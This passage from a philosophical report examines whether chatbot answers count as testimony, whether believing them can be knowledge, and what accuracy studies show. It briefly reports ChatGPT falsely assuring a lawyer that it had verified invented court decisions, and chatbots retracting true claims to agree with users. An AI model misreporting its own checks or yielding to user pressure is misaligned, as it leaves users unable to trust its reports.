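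Burge thinks reflection on how people actually rely on testimony is among the best grounds for accepting his principle. Children could not learn to speak or reason without trusting people first, but nobody depends on a chatbot in that way. Chatbots can also mislead users by sounding as if they have changed their minds. A person who says "You're right, I was mistaken" has usually reconsidered the matter, but a chatbot trained on raters' preferences may produce the same sentence when the user is wrong.

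Other philosophers want to widen the category of testimony. Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, argues that theories of testimony do not need conditions that only humans could meet. Even if he is right, this would not show that users are entitled to believe chatbots by default, since reductionists count human reports as testimony and still ask for evidence.

### Is known fabrication a standing defeater?

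DuVall argues against trusting chatbots by default. He says an anti-reductionist will always have a defeater for a chatbot's answer, because choosing a string of probable tokens is not a process that deserves trust. He compares two laboratories whose predictions are equally accurate. One does careful science, and the other consults a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. He says we should trust the careful laboratory more, and perhaps should not trust the other at all.

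The example is less decisive than it looks. We distrust the toy because its answers have no connection with the facts, so we expect its success to end. A language model's answers about common medicines are connected to the facts through its training text. DuVall also allows that users can have good inductive reasons to think a model is reliable on certain kinds of question. Users could answer the defeater with such reasons, so it may not always succeed.

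Many people know more about chatbots' tendency to make things up than about how chatbots work. This alone doesn't justify rejecting every answer, since everyone also knows that people lie and make mistakes, and we still believe strangers about where they grew up. How much doubt it should raise depends on the topic. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 times in 100 about common painkillers but only 30 times in 100 about the titles of obscure dissertations. Knowing that chatbots sometimes make things up should barely lower a user's confidence in the chatbot's answers about painkillers, but it should stop her from believing a title without checking it.

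A user who knows roughly where chatbots fabricate can make this distinction. Someone who has heard only that chatbots make things up has some reason to doubt every answer but cannot tell how strong that reason is, so she needs to learn more before relying on an answer about her heart medicine. A local reductionist would agree. In practice, the two camps now differ most over users who have never heard that chatbots fabricate, or who do not realise that they are talking to one.

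The default also looks weak when a chatbot makes statements about itself. Petruzella objects that people trust chatbots on history or law but dismiss whatever they say about their inner states, and he suspects that convenience explains the difference better than evidence does. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, offers evidence that could justify some of the caution. She traced models' standard denials of consciousness through their training and found that the wording was almost absent from the initial body of text but common in the small set of example conversations developers used later. A model trained on those examples would probably produce the denials whether or not they were true.

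The same caution applies to more ordinary statements that a chatbot makes about itself. In Magnus's account, for example, ChatGPT falsely assured a lawyer that it had confirmed the court decisions it had cited. A user who asks "Did you check that?" is also asking the chatbot about what it did, and a "yes" should not reassure her unless she can see the source it used.

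## The view that a chatbot cannot testify at all

Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree about when a hearer may take someone's word. Some philosophers object that a chatbot cannot testify at all. They think that someone who testifies takes responsibility for what she says, and that a machine cannot do this. If they are right, neither camp's rule for trusting testimony applies directly to a chatbot.

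### Telling as giving one's word

Suppose the user with the sore back notices that her pharmacist, who also takes daily aspirin, never takes ibuprofen. She might infer that the two don't mix. The pharmacist's habit is evidence, as dark clouds are evidence of rain, but the pharmacist hasn't told her anything. If the pharmacist then advises her not to combine the two, the assurance view holds that she gains a different kind of reason. Richard Moran argues in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005) that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the hearer a reason to believe it. The pharmacist's statement is somewhat like a promise, which gives a reason to expect something because the person who made it is answerable for it.

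Moran thinks that if we treat testimony as ordinary evidence, it is puzzling that we usually give more weight to a deliberate statement than to words someone mutters in her sleep. A photograph loses value as evidence once we learn that someone arranged the scene to convince us, and speakers also choose their words to convince us. The assurance view can explain why we give the deliberate statement more weight, because only that statement commits the speaker.

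Edward Hinchman, in "Telling as Inviting to Trust" (2005), describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. A hearer who accepts the invitation gains a right to believe what they are told if the speaker is trustworthy and nothing suggests otherwise. A confident guarantee from an unreliable speaker therefore doesn't give the hearer that right.

Jennifer Lackey objects that an eavesdropper can learn as much as the person addressed. If someone in the next room overhears a pharmacist's advice to a customer, she has the same grounds as the customer for thinking it true, although the pharmacist assured her of nothing. An assurance theorist can reply that only the customer may complain if the advice turns out to be wrong. That difference is real, but the advice is equally likely to be true whichever of them hears it.

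### The testimony gap

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) applies a related idea to machines. It starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion as an act that commits the speaker. Someone who claims that an object is made wholly of copper is also committed to the claims that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium, and she must give reasons if others challenge her. The commitments extend to action, so a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire without knowing that he should run does not grasp what he has said. Other people keep track of a speaker's commitments and may criticise her, stop listening to her or, in cases of professional malpractice, punish her.

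The next step is that nobody can hold a machine responsible. Sparrow and Flenady think that responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse and that we could punish. They argue that we tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices, and that we would have no idea how to do this with something that looked like a filing cabinet. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but their argument needs only the widely accepted conclusion that machines are not moral agents.

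They argue that machines therefore cannot assert anything. A machine's "statement" is not testimony, and it is worthless as evidence or as a reason to act unless a human vouches for it. They call this the testimony gap, after the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody may be answerable for what an AI system does. They suggest that people rarely notice the gap because someone has nearly always vouched for the machines we use.

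Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion is stronger than their argument supports, as one of their own examples shows. They compare AI outputs to the squawks of Brandom's imagined parrot, trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot makes no judgment and couldn't defend one, but Brandom still allows a listener to infer that something red is nearby, because the squawks and red things reliably go together. Similarly, an AI output can give a reason for belief to anyone who knows that it reliably goes with the facts, even if it isn't the kind of reason that testimony gives.

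They reply that the person who draws the inference is responsible for it. This seems right about who has to defend the belief, but it leaves open whether the belief has any support. They also point out that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light. Self-driving cars do stop at red lights, so the case against machine assertion has to rest mainly on responsibility.

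### Who can vouch for a machine?

Sparrow and Flenady accept the use of machines, and propose that others may rely on a machine's outputs when a suitably qualified and well-placed person vouches for them. The community decides who qualifies, based partly on professional membership and a history of sound judgment. The person vouching doesn't always have to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that she has watched it over time and found it reliable. If someone challenges her claim, answering "the machine said so" only excuses her. To justify the claim, she has to give reasons for relying on the machine.

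They compare this practice to common law, in which judges build on earlier decisions that later judges may overturn. A community can likewise withdraw its permission to rely on a machine, so people can only "plaster over" the gap and never close it. The community also has to consider more than reliability. If police use software to decide whom to arrest in a minority community that they have long over-policed, expert confirmation that the software is reliable doesn't settle whether they should act on it. That also depends on the history of policing there and what the arrests would do.

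On this proposal, a hospital that tested a chatbot on drug interactions and then offered it to patients could vouch for its answers on that subject. A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case. For example, OpenAI's general warning about ChatGPT's accuracy is hard to reconcile with vouching for any particular answer. Sparrow and Flenady also think it can be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they never endorsed and had no way to check.

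The user could perhaps vouch for the chatbot herself after comparing its answers with printed leaflets. She may not count as suitably qualified, but requiring social standing seems too strict when the only question is what she may believe. A cook who has tested her oven with a thermometer may conclude that it runs hot, even if nobody recognises her as an authority on ovens. Social standing matters more when other people will rely on the user's word.

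### Can a chatbot assert anything?

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) gives three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. First, chatbots give information, which is partly why people keep using them. Second, their outputs seem to include different kinds of speech, which is why a false sentence worries us more in an answer than in a short story we asked for. Third, when someone challenges a claim, chatbots often defend it, explain it or withdraw it. Williams and Bayne don't think this proves that chatbots assert, since assertion may require understanding, beliefs and intentions that chatbots lack.

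In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for making an assertion. A speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement, because its outputs only continue text. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second requirement.

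Williams and Bayne explain that sanctions in this sense require listeners to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to their judgments. To show why this is not enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but nobody would say that it makes assertions, because a bad reputation does it no harm. They think losing credibility could be bad for a system only if it were conscious or cared about something, and they see little reason to believe either of current chatbots.

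A company suffers when its chatbot loses credibility, so perhaps the company asserts things through the chatbot. Philip Nickel proposed a view like this in 2013, using the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne object that in ordinary cases it is clear whose proxy is speaking. The father knows what his daughter will ask for, but nobody at the developer knows what its chatbot will tell the user about aspirin. Nickel's model better fits a shop's chatbot that only repeats a returns policy the shop has approved. Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots proto-asserters, a category they base on how children gradually learn to assert.

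In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that chatbots do not make assertions. A cooperative speaker considers her listener's goals and tries to get things right for that listener. Almotahari regards this as a form of respect that we must return, since otherwise we would be taking advantage of the speaker. We owe chatbots no such respect, he argues, so they cannot have been showing it to us. They are therefore not cooperative speakers, and on his account only something that can be a cooperative speaker can assert.

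Someone who thinks chatbots do take users' goals into account could reject the argument by denying that users therefore owe a machine anything. But even if Almotahari is right, users can learn from chatbots. He suggests chatbots may be like reliable clocks, and borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and indicators, from which we can tell things.

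### Between a speaker and an instrument

An instrument-based belief is a belief that a person forms from an instrument's reading, such as a driver's belief from the fuel gauge that the tank is half full. Ernest Sosa holds that such a belief is justified only if the instrument is reliable and the person has some basis for assuming so. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, thinks this category fits chatbots badly because it was made for gauges and indicator lights, whereas a chatbot produces sentences. Testimony involves sentences, but most theories of it assume a human speaker with intentions and responsibilities. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that people form from a machine's sentences.

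Freiman and Boaz Miller had also introduced the term "quasi-testimony" for machine speech. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) develops the idea under the name "AI-testimony", which he defines more narrowly than this report does. The output must state or imply something, an AI must generate it with no other human directly involved, and receiving it must feel much like hearing from a person. This excludes a recorded station announcement and a phone that reads out a text message from someone's brother.

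These categories let us describe chatbots without treating them as people, but they don't establish when a user should believe one. Freiman's conditions for gaining knowledge from AI-testimony require the statement to be true but don't require the chatbot to be reliable. Taken literally, they imply that a user who believes a chatbot's lucky guess about a stranger's birthday knows the birthday. Duncan Pritchard's theory of knowledge rules this out because it requires that the belief could not easily have been false.

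Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, classifies beliefs by how the user regards the source. A user who takes an answer at face value regards the chatbot as a testifier, while one who treats the answer as a clue to something else regards the chatbot as an instrument. Someone who sets her clock ten minutes fast can read 1:55 and know that it is about 1:45. The clock is wrong but stable, meaning that its readings vary with the time in a regular way. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" as a Japanese word for losing. A translator who knows this can put in the right word. Users can also test a chatbot repeatedly and share its quirks, which they could hardly do with a person.

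Iizuka considers how much it would help users to sort true answers from false ones among those they take at face value. Suppose a share *a* of a chatbot's answers are true, and a user correctly accepts or ignores an answer with probability *b*, whether it is true or false. The probability that an answer she accepts is true is then *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and she sorts correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers she accepts will be true. If she sorts correctly only half the time, the figure stays at 60%. Iizuka presents this as a simple model and says nobody yet knows how well people can sort chatbot answers. Users may do badly if they look for the signs that a human speaker is unreliable.

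Treating a chatbot as an instrument works well for translation, where users can correct for known errors. It is less useful to someone who asks about two medicines and reads "Yes, you can take these together." Unless she knows when the chatbot gets such questions wrong, she can't correct for its errors. Treating the chatbot as a testifier instead doesn't make it reliable.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) shares Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless. He argues that users needn't be deluded, because they can make believe that the chatbot speaks. Make-believe can teach us about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is.

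Joseph Weizenbaum invented ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. He was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and concluded that even a simple program could induce delusional thinking. Mallory thinks she was probably engaged in make-believe, more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, though he accepts that some users do mistake chatbots for people. Make-believe is a less natural description of a user who wants to know about her heart medicine, although she may pretend only that someone is speaking and sincerely believe the answer.

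Pretending that something speaks doesn't make it informative. Mallory observes that a pocket calculator means nothing by its digits, but we can treat them as an answer because they reliably match the sum. People can also pretend that a Ouija board is answering them, but they learn nothing about the world because its letters don't reliably match the facts. For him, whether to trust a particular chatbot therefore depends on facts about its design and training data.

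### Lackey's teacher

Lackey describes a schoolteacher who believes in creationism as a matter of faith but thinks she should teach what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children seem to learn this from her even though she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that a speaker can pass on knowledge she lacks, as long as her statement is reliable.

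If Lackey is right, a chatbot's lack of beliefs would not by itself stop people from learning from it. But the teacher in her example takes responsibility for her lesson, and parents can complain to her if she gets it wrong. The example therefore counts against requiring belief but not against requiring responsibility. Freiman notes that Lackey herself limits testimony to persons. The teacher is also reliable because she looks things up and reports what she finds. A user would need a comparable reason to think a chatbot's statements are reliable.

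### What changes for the user

A thermometer makes no claims and can't be held accountable, but a parent can still learn from it that her child has a fever. According to Freiman, Elizabeth Fricker takes a similar view of automated station announcements. She calls them "fake testimony" but accepts that a passenger who finds out that a machine produced them still has her basis for believing them. So even if chatbots cannot testify, believing one can be rational, though the user needs different evidence than she would for testimony.

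On this view, signs of sincerity that would support a pharmacist's word give the user no reason to believe a chatbot. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory test may produce it using calibrated equipment, with logs and later checks that could expose a mistake. A language model working only from text may produce the same words because such reports usually contain such numbers. The user therefore needs other evidence, such as the results of an accuracy test on similar questions or a drug database entry that the chatbot has retrieved and shown her.

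The view that chatbots cannot testify also narrows the dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists. If a chatbot's answers are not testimony, a right to believe testimony by default doesn't cover them, and both camps can ask for evidence as they would with an unfamiliar instrument. Like Fricker, Sosa allows this evidence to come from other people, so a user could rely on the word of a pharmacist who has tested the chatbot on common painkillers.

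She also cannot refer questions to a chatbot as she could to a pharmacist. If her sister asks why she thinks ibuprofen is safe with another medicine, the pharmacist would owe both of them an explanation, but the chatbot's reply would be another output for which it takes no responsibility. If she simply tells her sister that the medicines are safe together, she gives her own word, and her sister can reasonably ask what she checked.

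## The view that high accuracy is not enough for knowledge

Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that no one can gain knowledge simply by trusting generative AI, the technology behind today's chatbots. He accepts that it is mostly accurate, but thinks its answers could too easily have been false. On this view, even if a chatbot is more like an instrument than a speaker, a user can't settle whether to believe it just by finding out how often it is right, even if that figure is very high.

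### The safety condition

Suppose a clock has stopped at 8:14, and someone happens to look at it at 8:14. Her belief about the time is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually good evidence. But she doesn't know the time, since looking a minute later would have given her a false belief. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) uses this standard example to show that her belief is not safe, meaning that it could easily have been false.

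Philosophers explain "easily" in terms of possible worlds, or ways things could have gone. A belief is safe if it is true in the nearby worlds (those much like the actual one) where the person forms it in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* dates the idea to around 2000, when several authors proposed similar versions.

A person's surroundings can also make a belief unsafe. In an example from Alvin Goldman, a driver looks at a real barn in an area full of convincing fake barn fronts. His eyesight is good and he correctly believes he is seeing a barn, but he could easily have been looking at a fake.

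### The argument step by step

Pritchard separates trust in people from trust in objects. He thinks an informant deserves the trust we place in people only if she presents what she believes to be true. By this standard, he argues, Lackey's creationist teacher doesn't deserve it. Her pupils should rely on what she teaches about evolution, but they would feel betrayed if they learned that she didn't believe it. He thinks a chatbot doesn't deserve it either, because it has no beliefs to present, so people can trust it only as they trust a car or a parachute, which is mostly reliance.

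His next premise is that relying on an object is appropriate only if it could not easily fail. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. He thinks nobody should trust it, even though it is statistically reliable. Skydivers carry a reserve parachute, he says, so that a single failure can't easily kill them.

The example doesn't cleanly test his view, because a reader could agree with him about the parachute just because one failure in a hundred is far too many for something so dangerous, whatever the cause. The reserve also lowers the risk. If each parachute independently fails once in 100 jumps, both fail together only once in 10,000.

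Pritchard's lottery example separates the two ideas better. Someone who concludes from the long odds that her ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but Pritchard says she doesn't know it, because she would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. She would know it if she read the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers. This seems correct even if the newspaper was more likely to misprint the result than her ticket was to win. He takes the example to show that knowledge requires safety, not just a high probability of being right.

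The last premise is that generative AI easily produces falsehoods. Pritchard points out that it invents sources, and that it usually takes back a false claim as soon as a user objects. It may also describe one image correctly but badly misdescribe another that looks the same to people. He concludes that these systems are usually accurate because they imitate what experts would say, but are fundamentally unconcerned with truth, which he calls "epistemic indifference", a term he takes from Johan Fredrikzon. If he is right, a user who believes only on a chatbot's word that she can take ibuprofen with paracetamol has a true belief but not knowledge.

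The conclusion applies only to trusting AI without other support. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge from a chatbot if they check its answers, so the user could know that the medicines are safe together once she had read the leaflet. He also leaves open the possibility that developers will remove the faults that make present systems unsafe.

### Are chatbots indifferent to truth?

Magnus and others call chatbot output "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. The best-known version is "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), by Hicks, Humphries and Slater. Wyatt explains in *Output first*, a set of lecture slides on the debate, that they distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which isn't. They hold that chatbots produce at least the soft kind.

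In a companion paper, *AI and Bullshit*, Pritchard (2026) rejects the label "bullshitter" for AI. A bullshitter has motives, such as wanting to impress people, that matter more to them than the truth. AI has no motives, so it "doesn't even rise to the level of indifference". He still thinks AI and bullshitters are untrustworthy for similar reasons, since what they produce isn't tied closely enough to the truth.

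A railway timetable can be dependable without any concern for truth, so a lack of concern can't by itself make a chatbot unsafe. A chatbot is unsafe if its outputs don't depend closely enough on the facts. Pritchard argues that they are disconnected from the facts because developers train AI only on human responses to the world, not on the world itself. But an encyclopedia compiled entirely from other books is also connected to the world only indirectly, and it can be very dependable if the books are good and the compilers careful.

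Developers also do more than train models to imitate text. Slater, in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, repeats the charge of indifference but notes that technology companies have made reducing false outputs a high priority. Wyatt reports that Gunkel and Coghlan object to the "bullshit" charge. They argue that models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, and they would apply the word to particular outputs, depending on their flaws. Wyatt develops this idea, counting an output as bullshit if it is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but does nothing to further it. This definition covers a list of five articles that don't exist, but not a report that finds real flaws in a draft paper.

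This is a sensible way to use the word, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe an answer, because she can't apply the word until she knows whether the answer is good. To decide, she needs to know how the system produces its answers and how often that process goes wrong. Pritchard's argument also depends on these two things.

His evidence from retractions is weaker than it looks. He cites no study of how often chatbots retract false claims, and ChatGPT stood by the court decisions it had invented for Magnus's lawyer. Training that rewards agreement may also lead a chatbot to retract true claims. A better test would challenge a chatbot's right and wrong answers in the same words and compare how often it retracts each. If it retracts both equally often, its retractions reflect pressure from the user rather than the facts. If it mostly retracts the wrong ones, it is responding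 to something connected with the truth. But this test would measure only how the chatbot handles objections, and one that gives way too easily could still have produced its first answer reliably.

### Would human experts pass the same test?

Pharmacists make mistakes too, and people still gain knowledge from them. Pritchard says that their errors differ in kind from an AI's hallucinations. A confused expert is at least trying to give accurate information, and a dishonest one says what she believes to be false, but a hallucination involves neither confusion nor deceit.

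This difference concerns why errors happen, but safety depends on how easily they happen. A pharmacist at the end of a double shift could easily misread a label, however much she cares about getting it right. Pritchard therefore also has to show that sources that aim at the truth go wrong less easily than sources that don't. That is plausible for a pharmacist who notices when she is unsure and looks things up, but it is less obvious when she is compared with a chatbot on a question that thousands of published pages answer in the same way.

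Vandenburgh had already argued that an accurate machine may justify a belief without providing knowledge. In his main example, a hospital's model detects Covid from chest X-rays, but relies partly on the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, which differed between the healthy and infected patients in its training images. Its diagnosis may be right, but could have been different if the patient had stood differently.

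Vandenburgh is more lenient than Pritchard about strange errors. Someone could fool zoo visitors by disguising a mule as a zebra, but visitors to ordinary zoos can still know that they are seeing a zebra, because hardly anyone does this. He thinks an error can prevent knowledge only if it is likely enough where people actually use the system. Mistakes about subtly altered images therefore have little bearing on an answer to a typed question about painkillers, but invented sources matter because they turn up in ordinary use. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen relied heavily on image errors to argue that many true beliefs based on AI are unsafe. Vandenburgh's view casts doubt on that argument if Pedersen means it to cover chatbots' answers.

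Vandenburgh says we shouldn't trust a person who says what she knows 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%. A chatbot that fabricates unpredictably on every topic would be much like her, but one that fabricates mainly about obscure dissertations would be more like a person who is dependable about medicine and makes things up about fishing.

### How finely to describe the method

Whether a belief is safe depends on how we describe the method used to form it. If we describe the user's method as "believing whatever a chatbot says", it also covers questions about strangers' birthdays and could easily have led her to a false belief. If we describe it as "believing a well-documented fact from a system that quotes its source", it may rarely lead to one. Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, has long faced the same difficulty, known as the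 generality problem.

In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) shows why the narrowest description of a method is not always the best. Suppose someone multiplies numbers by adding them. This nearly always fails, but it works for two times two. If we describe the method as "adding in order to multiply two by two", it never fails. With descriptions this narrow, any true belief could count as the product of a perfectly reliable method.

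Buijsman would instead keep the broad description, "believing what the AI says", and measure reliability over a limited range of cases. He would choose those cases by the content of the belief and by how similar their inputs are to the actual one, not by how well the system performs on them. He reports that software for judging gender from photographs of faces was right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% of the time for the group it handled worst. An average over all faces would misdescribe its reliability for both groups.

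On this approach, the user with the sore back can't dismiss the chatbot's error about aspirin on the grounds that she only asked about paracetamol. Both questions are about common painkillers and use almost the same words, so they belong in the same range, while a question about a dissertation title falls outside it.

Defenders of safety have a similar problem. Ibuprofen and paracetamol are safe together because of how the drugs work, which could not easily have been different. If safety required only that this belief could not easily have been false, someone who reached it by tossing a coin would meet the requirement. Many philosophers, including Pritchard, therefore also consider other beliefs the person could have formed in the same way, such as the belief that ibuprofen is safe with aspirin. Zhao argues in *Acta Analytica* that no rule for choosing these other beliefs gives the right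 result in both of two test cases, one of lucky belief and one of knowledge.

When an AI system quotes its source, the user may have fewer kinds of error to consider. At the UC Irvine conference, Edward Mark proposed treating language models as reporters of what an authority says. On this view, a user can be justified in believing an answer if the authority said it, the model reports such statements reliably, and the user has good reason to think it does. If a chatbot quotes the NHS on ibuprofen, the user has to consider how often it misquotes or picks the wrong passage, but not how often it invents facts when it has no source.

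### Does rational belief need safety?

Some philosophers doubt that even knowledge requires safety. In an example from Juan Comesaña, a guest on his way to a Halloween party asks a woman at a crossroads where it is, and she correctly sends him down the left-hand road. He doesn't know that the host wants to avoid a man called Michael and would have moved the party if Michael had appeared. The guest nearly came disguised as Michael. If he had, he would have received the same directions, and they would have been wrong. He seems to know where the party is, though his belief could easily have been false. *Safety*, a book chapter on the example, modifies the safety condition instead of giving it up.

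A belief can be rational without being knowledge. The person who looked at the stopped clock was justified in her belief even though it was unsafe. Similarly, the careful user who checked her chatbot against leaflets may be justified in believing its next answer, even if Pritchard is right that she won't know it.

Vandenburgh connects the two through a principle some philosophers accept, that people should believe only what they know. He supports it with a legal example in which the fact that a company runs 80% of a city's buses is not enough to hold it liable for a crash or to stop looking for witnesses. But the example is about punishing someone and ending an inquiry, and a person can reasonably think the company was probably responsible without doing either. The principle also implies that the person who looked at the clock should not have believed it, although she had no reason to doubt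 it. In *Knowledge, justification, and (a sort of) safe belief*, Whiting (2020) proposes a second notion of safety that uses epistemically possible worlds, roughly the ways things could be for all the person knows. Such a requirement would suit rationality better because it depends on her information and not on facts she cannot discover.

Pritchard strengthens his lottery example by imagining that someone tears up your ticket because of the odds alone. He says you would be appalled because they didn't know that it had lost. But you could also be appalled because tearing up the ticket gains nothing, while checking it takes almost no effort and the prize could be huge. Destroying the ticket can be foolish even when it is rational to be nearly certain that it has lost. Similarly, the user can be rationally confident in a chatbot's answer and still have good reason to phone a pharmacist before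 she takes anything else with her heart medicine.

### What would decide between them

A reliabilist's best reply is to grant that chatbots are unreliable on some topics but insist that users can still form justified beliefs on the topics where chatbots do well. She can add that if an answer could easily have been false, small changes in the circumstances should produce errors. Similarly, we call a car fragile when it barely starts each morning because we expect a slightly colder morning to stop it. If a chatbot keeps giving the right answer however users word the question and however often they ask, it is hard to see how it could easily have been wrong.

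Suppose two chatbots each get 95% of their answers right on the same 100 questions about medicines. The first answers each question correctly on 95 of every 100 tries, so any of its right answers could have been wrong on another try. The second always gets the same 95 questions right and the other five wrong. They are equally reliable overall, but Pritchard's description fits the first much better.

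The second could still be a problem if its five bad questions look just like the others. A user who could easily have asked one of them would be in the position of the driver among the fake barns. But if all five are about rare herbal remedies, someone asking about paracetamol could not easily have asked one of them.

Researchers could therefore test Pritchard's view by asking a chatbot the same questions many times, in different words, and recording where it fails. Errors scattered across well-documented questions would support him. If the errors stayed within a few recognisable topics and the answers elsewhere were consistently correct, the reliabilist would have the better case, and users might even gain knowledge on those other topics by Pritchard's own standard. An overall accuracy score can't distinguish these two patterns, because a chatbot with either one would score 95%.

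## How accurate chatbots are and how far a track record carries

An accuracy score means little until we know what the testers asked, what they counted as an error, and whether the chatbot could search the web. Without search, a chatbot can use only what its model learned in training. A good test counts refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal doesn't mislead the user.

### News answers with web search

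*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest tests of chatbots with search. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o, and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash. The questions came from real audience searches, and the organisers did not select them for difficulty. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which chatbot had written each one, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

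That 45% includes problems other than false statements. The most common problem was sourcing (31% of answers), which includes citing a page that doesn't support the claim or citing nothing. Significant accuracy problems, meaning errors or misquotations that could materially mislead a reader, affected 20% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, three times ChatGPT's rate. But when the journalists rated factual accuracy separately from quotations, Gemini had the fewest significant problems, in 14% of its answers compared with 20% for ChatGPT.

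Many of the errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current Pope while also stating, correctly, that he had died in April. When asked about bird flu, it said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

An accuracy problem in one answer in five is a lot for ordinary questions, but the study has limits. Each prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would do. The raters also worked for publishers that fear losing their audience to chatbots, although project teams checked the evidence for every significant problem the raters reported. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish readership research organisation repeated the study and got similar results.

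The EBU also didn't measure how often people would have been misled if they had looked for the answers elsewhere. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) makes that comparison for one kind of question. With NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, NPR wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots corrected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They let a story pass unchallenged less often than search engines did. NPR counted a search as a failure when the relevant links on its first page led only to false information. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. Google objected that such questions are rare, and they don't measure everyday accuracy. But the comparison shows that a user won't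 necessarily do better by avoiding a chatbot that makes many mistakes.

### The same questions every day

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes asking several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. This repetition makes the test relevant to Pritchard's argument. The test began in mid-July 2026 and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

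Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and that none repeated the main piece of misinformation behind its more sensitive questions. But some answers changed from day to day. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. That figure wrongly included arrivals on 1 August, because Gemini had subtracted only July's arrivals from the total up to 1 August.

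The changing answers give Pritchard some support, because a user who read the right answer about the trophy could easily have read the wrong one the next day. But these errors mostly concern facts that had changed, so they are little evidence of whether chatbots give stable answers to settled questions, such as whether ibuprofen and paracetamol are safe together.

Legal questions are riskier, because laws change and differ from place to place. Full Fact found several chatbots giving rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In the EBU study, Perplexity claimed that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law doesn't regulate it. Gemini claimed that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them.

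### Closed-book answers and refusals

Developers often report closed-book results in a system card, a document that describes how they tested a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports that the model correctly answered 70.2% of the factual questions in SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and 70.8% of those in AA-Omniscience. These scores alone don't show how often the model would mislead a user, because the remaining 30% or so can include refusals as well as wrong answers.

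The notes do separate wrong answers from unsure ones for ECLeKTic, a deliberately hard test in 12 languages based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrong and was unsure about 55.2%, which the notes describe as well calibrated. But if it got the remaining 32.7% right, then about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong (12.1 out of 44.8). For a user who has received an answer, the 27% is the relevant figure, because she already knows that the model didn't decline.

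The same calculation narrows the gap between the two OpenAI models from 2025. Of the SimpleQA questions each model answered, the newer one got 54% wrong and the older one 76%. The newer model spared users many false answers by declining more often, but most of the answers it did give were still wrong.

### Why models keep guessing

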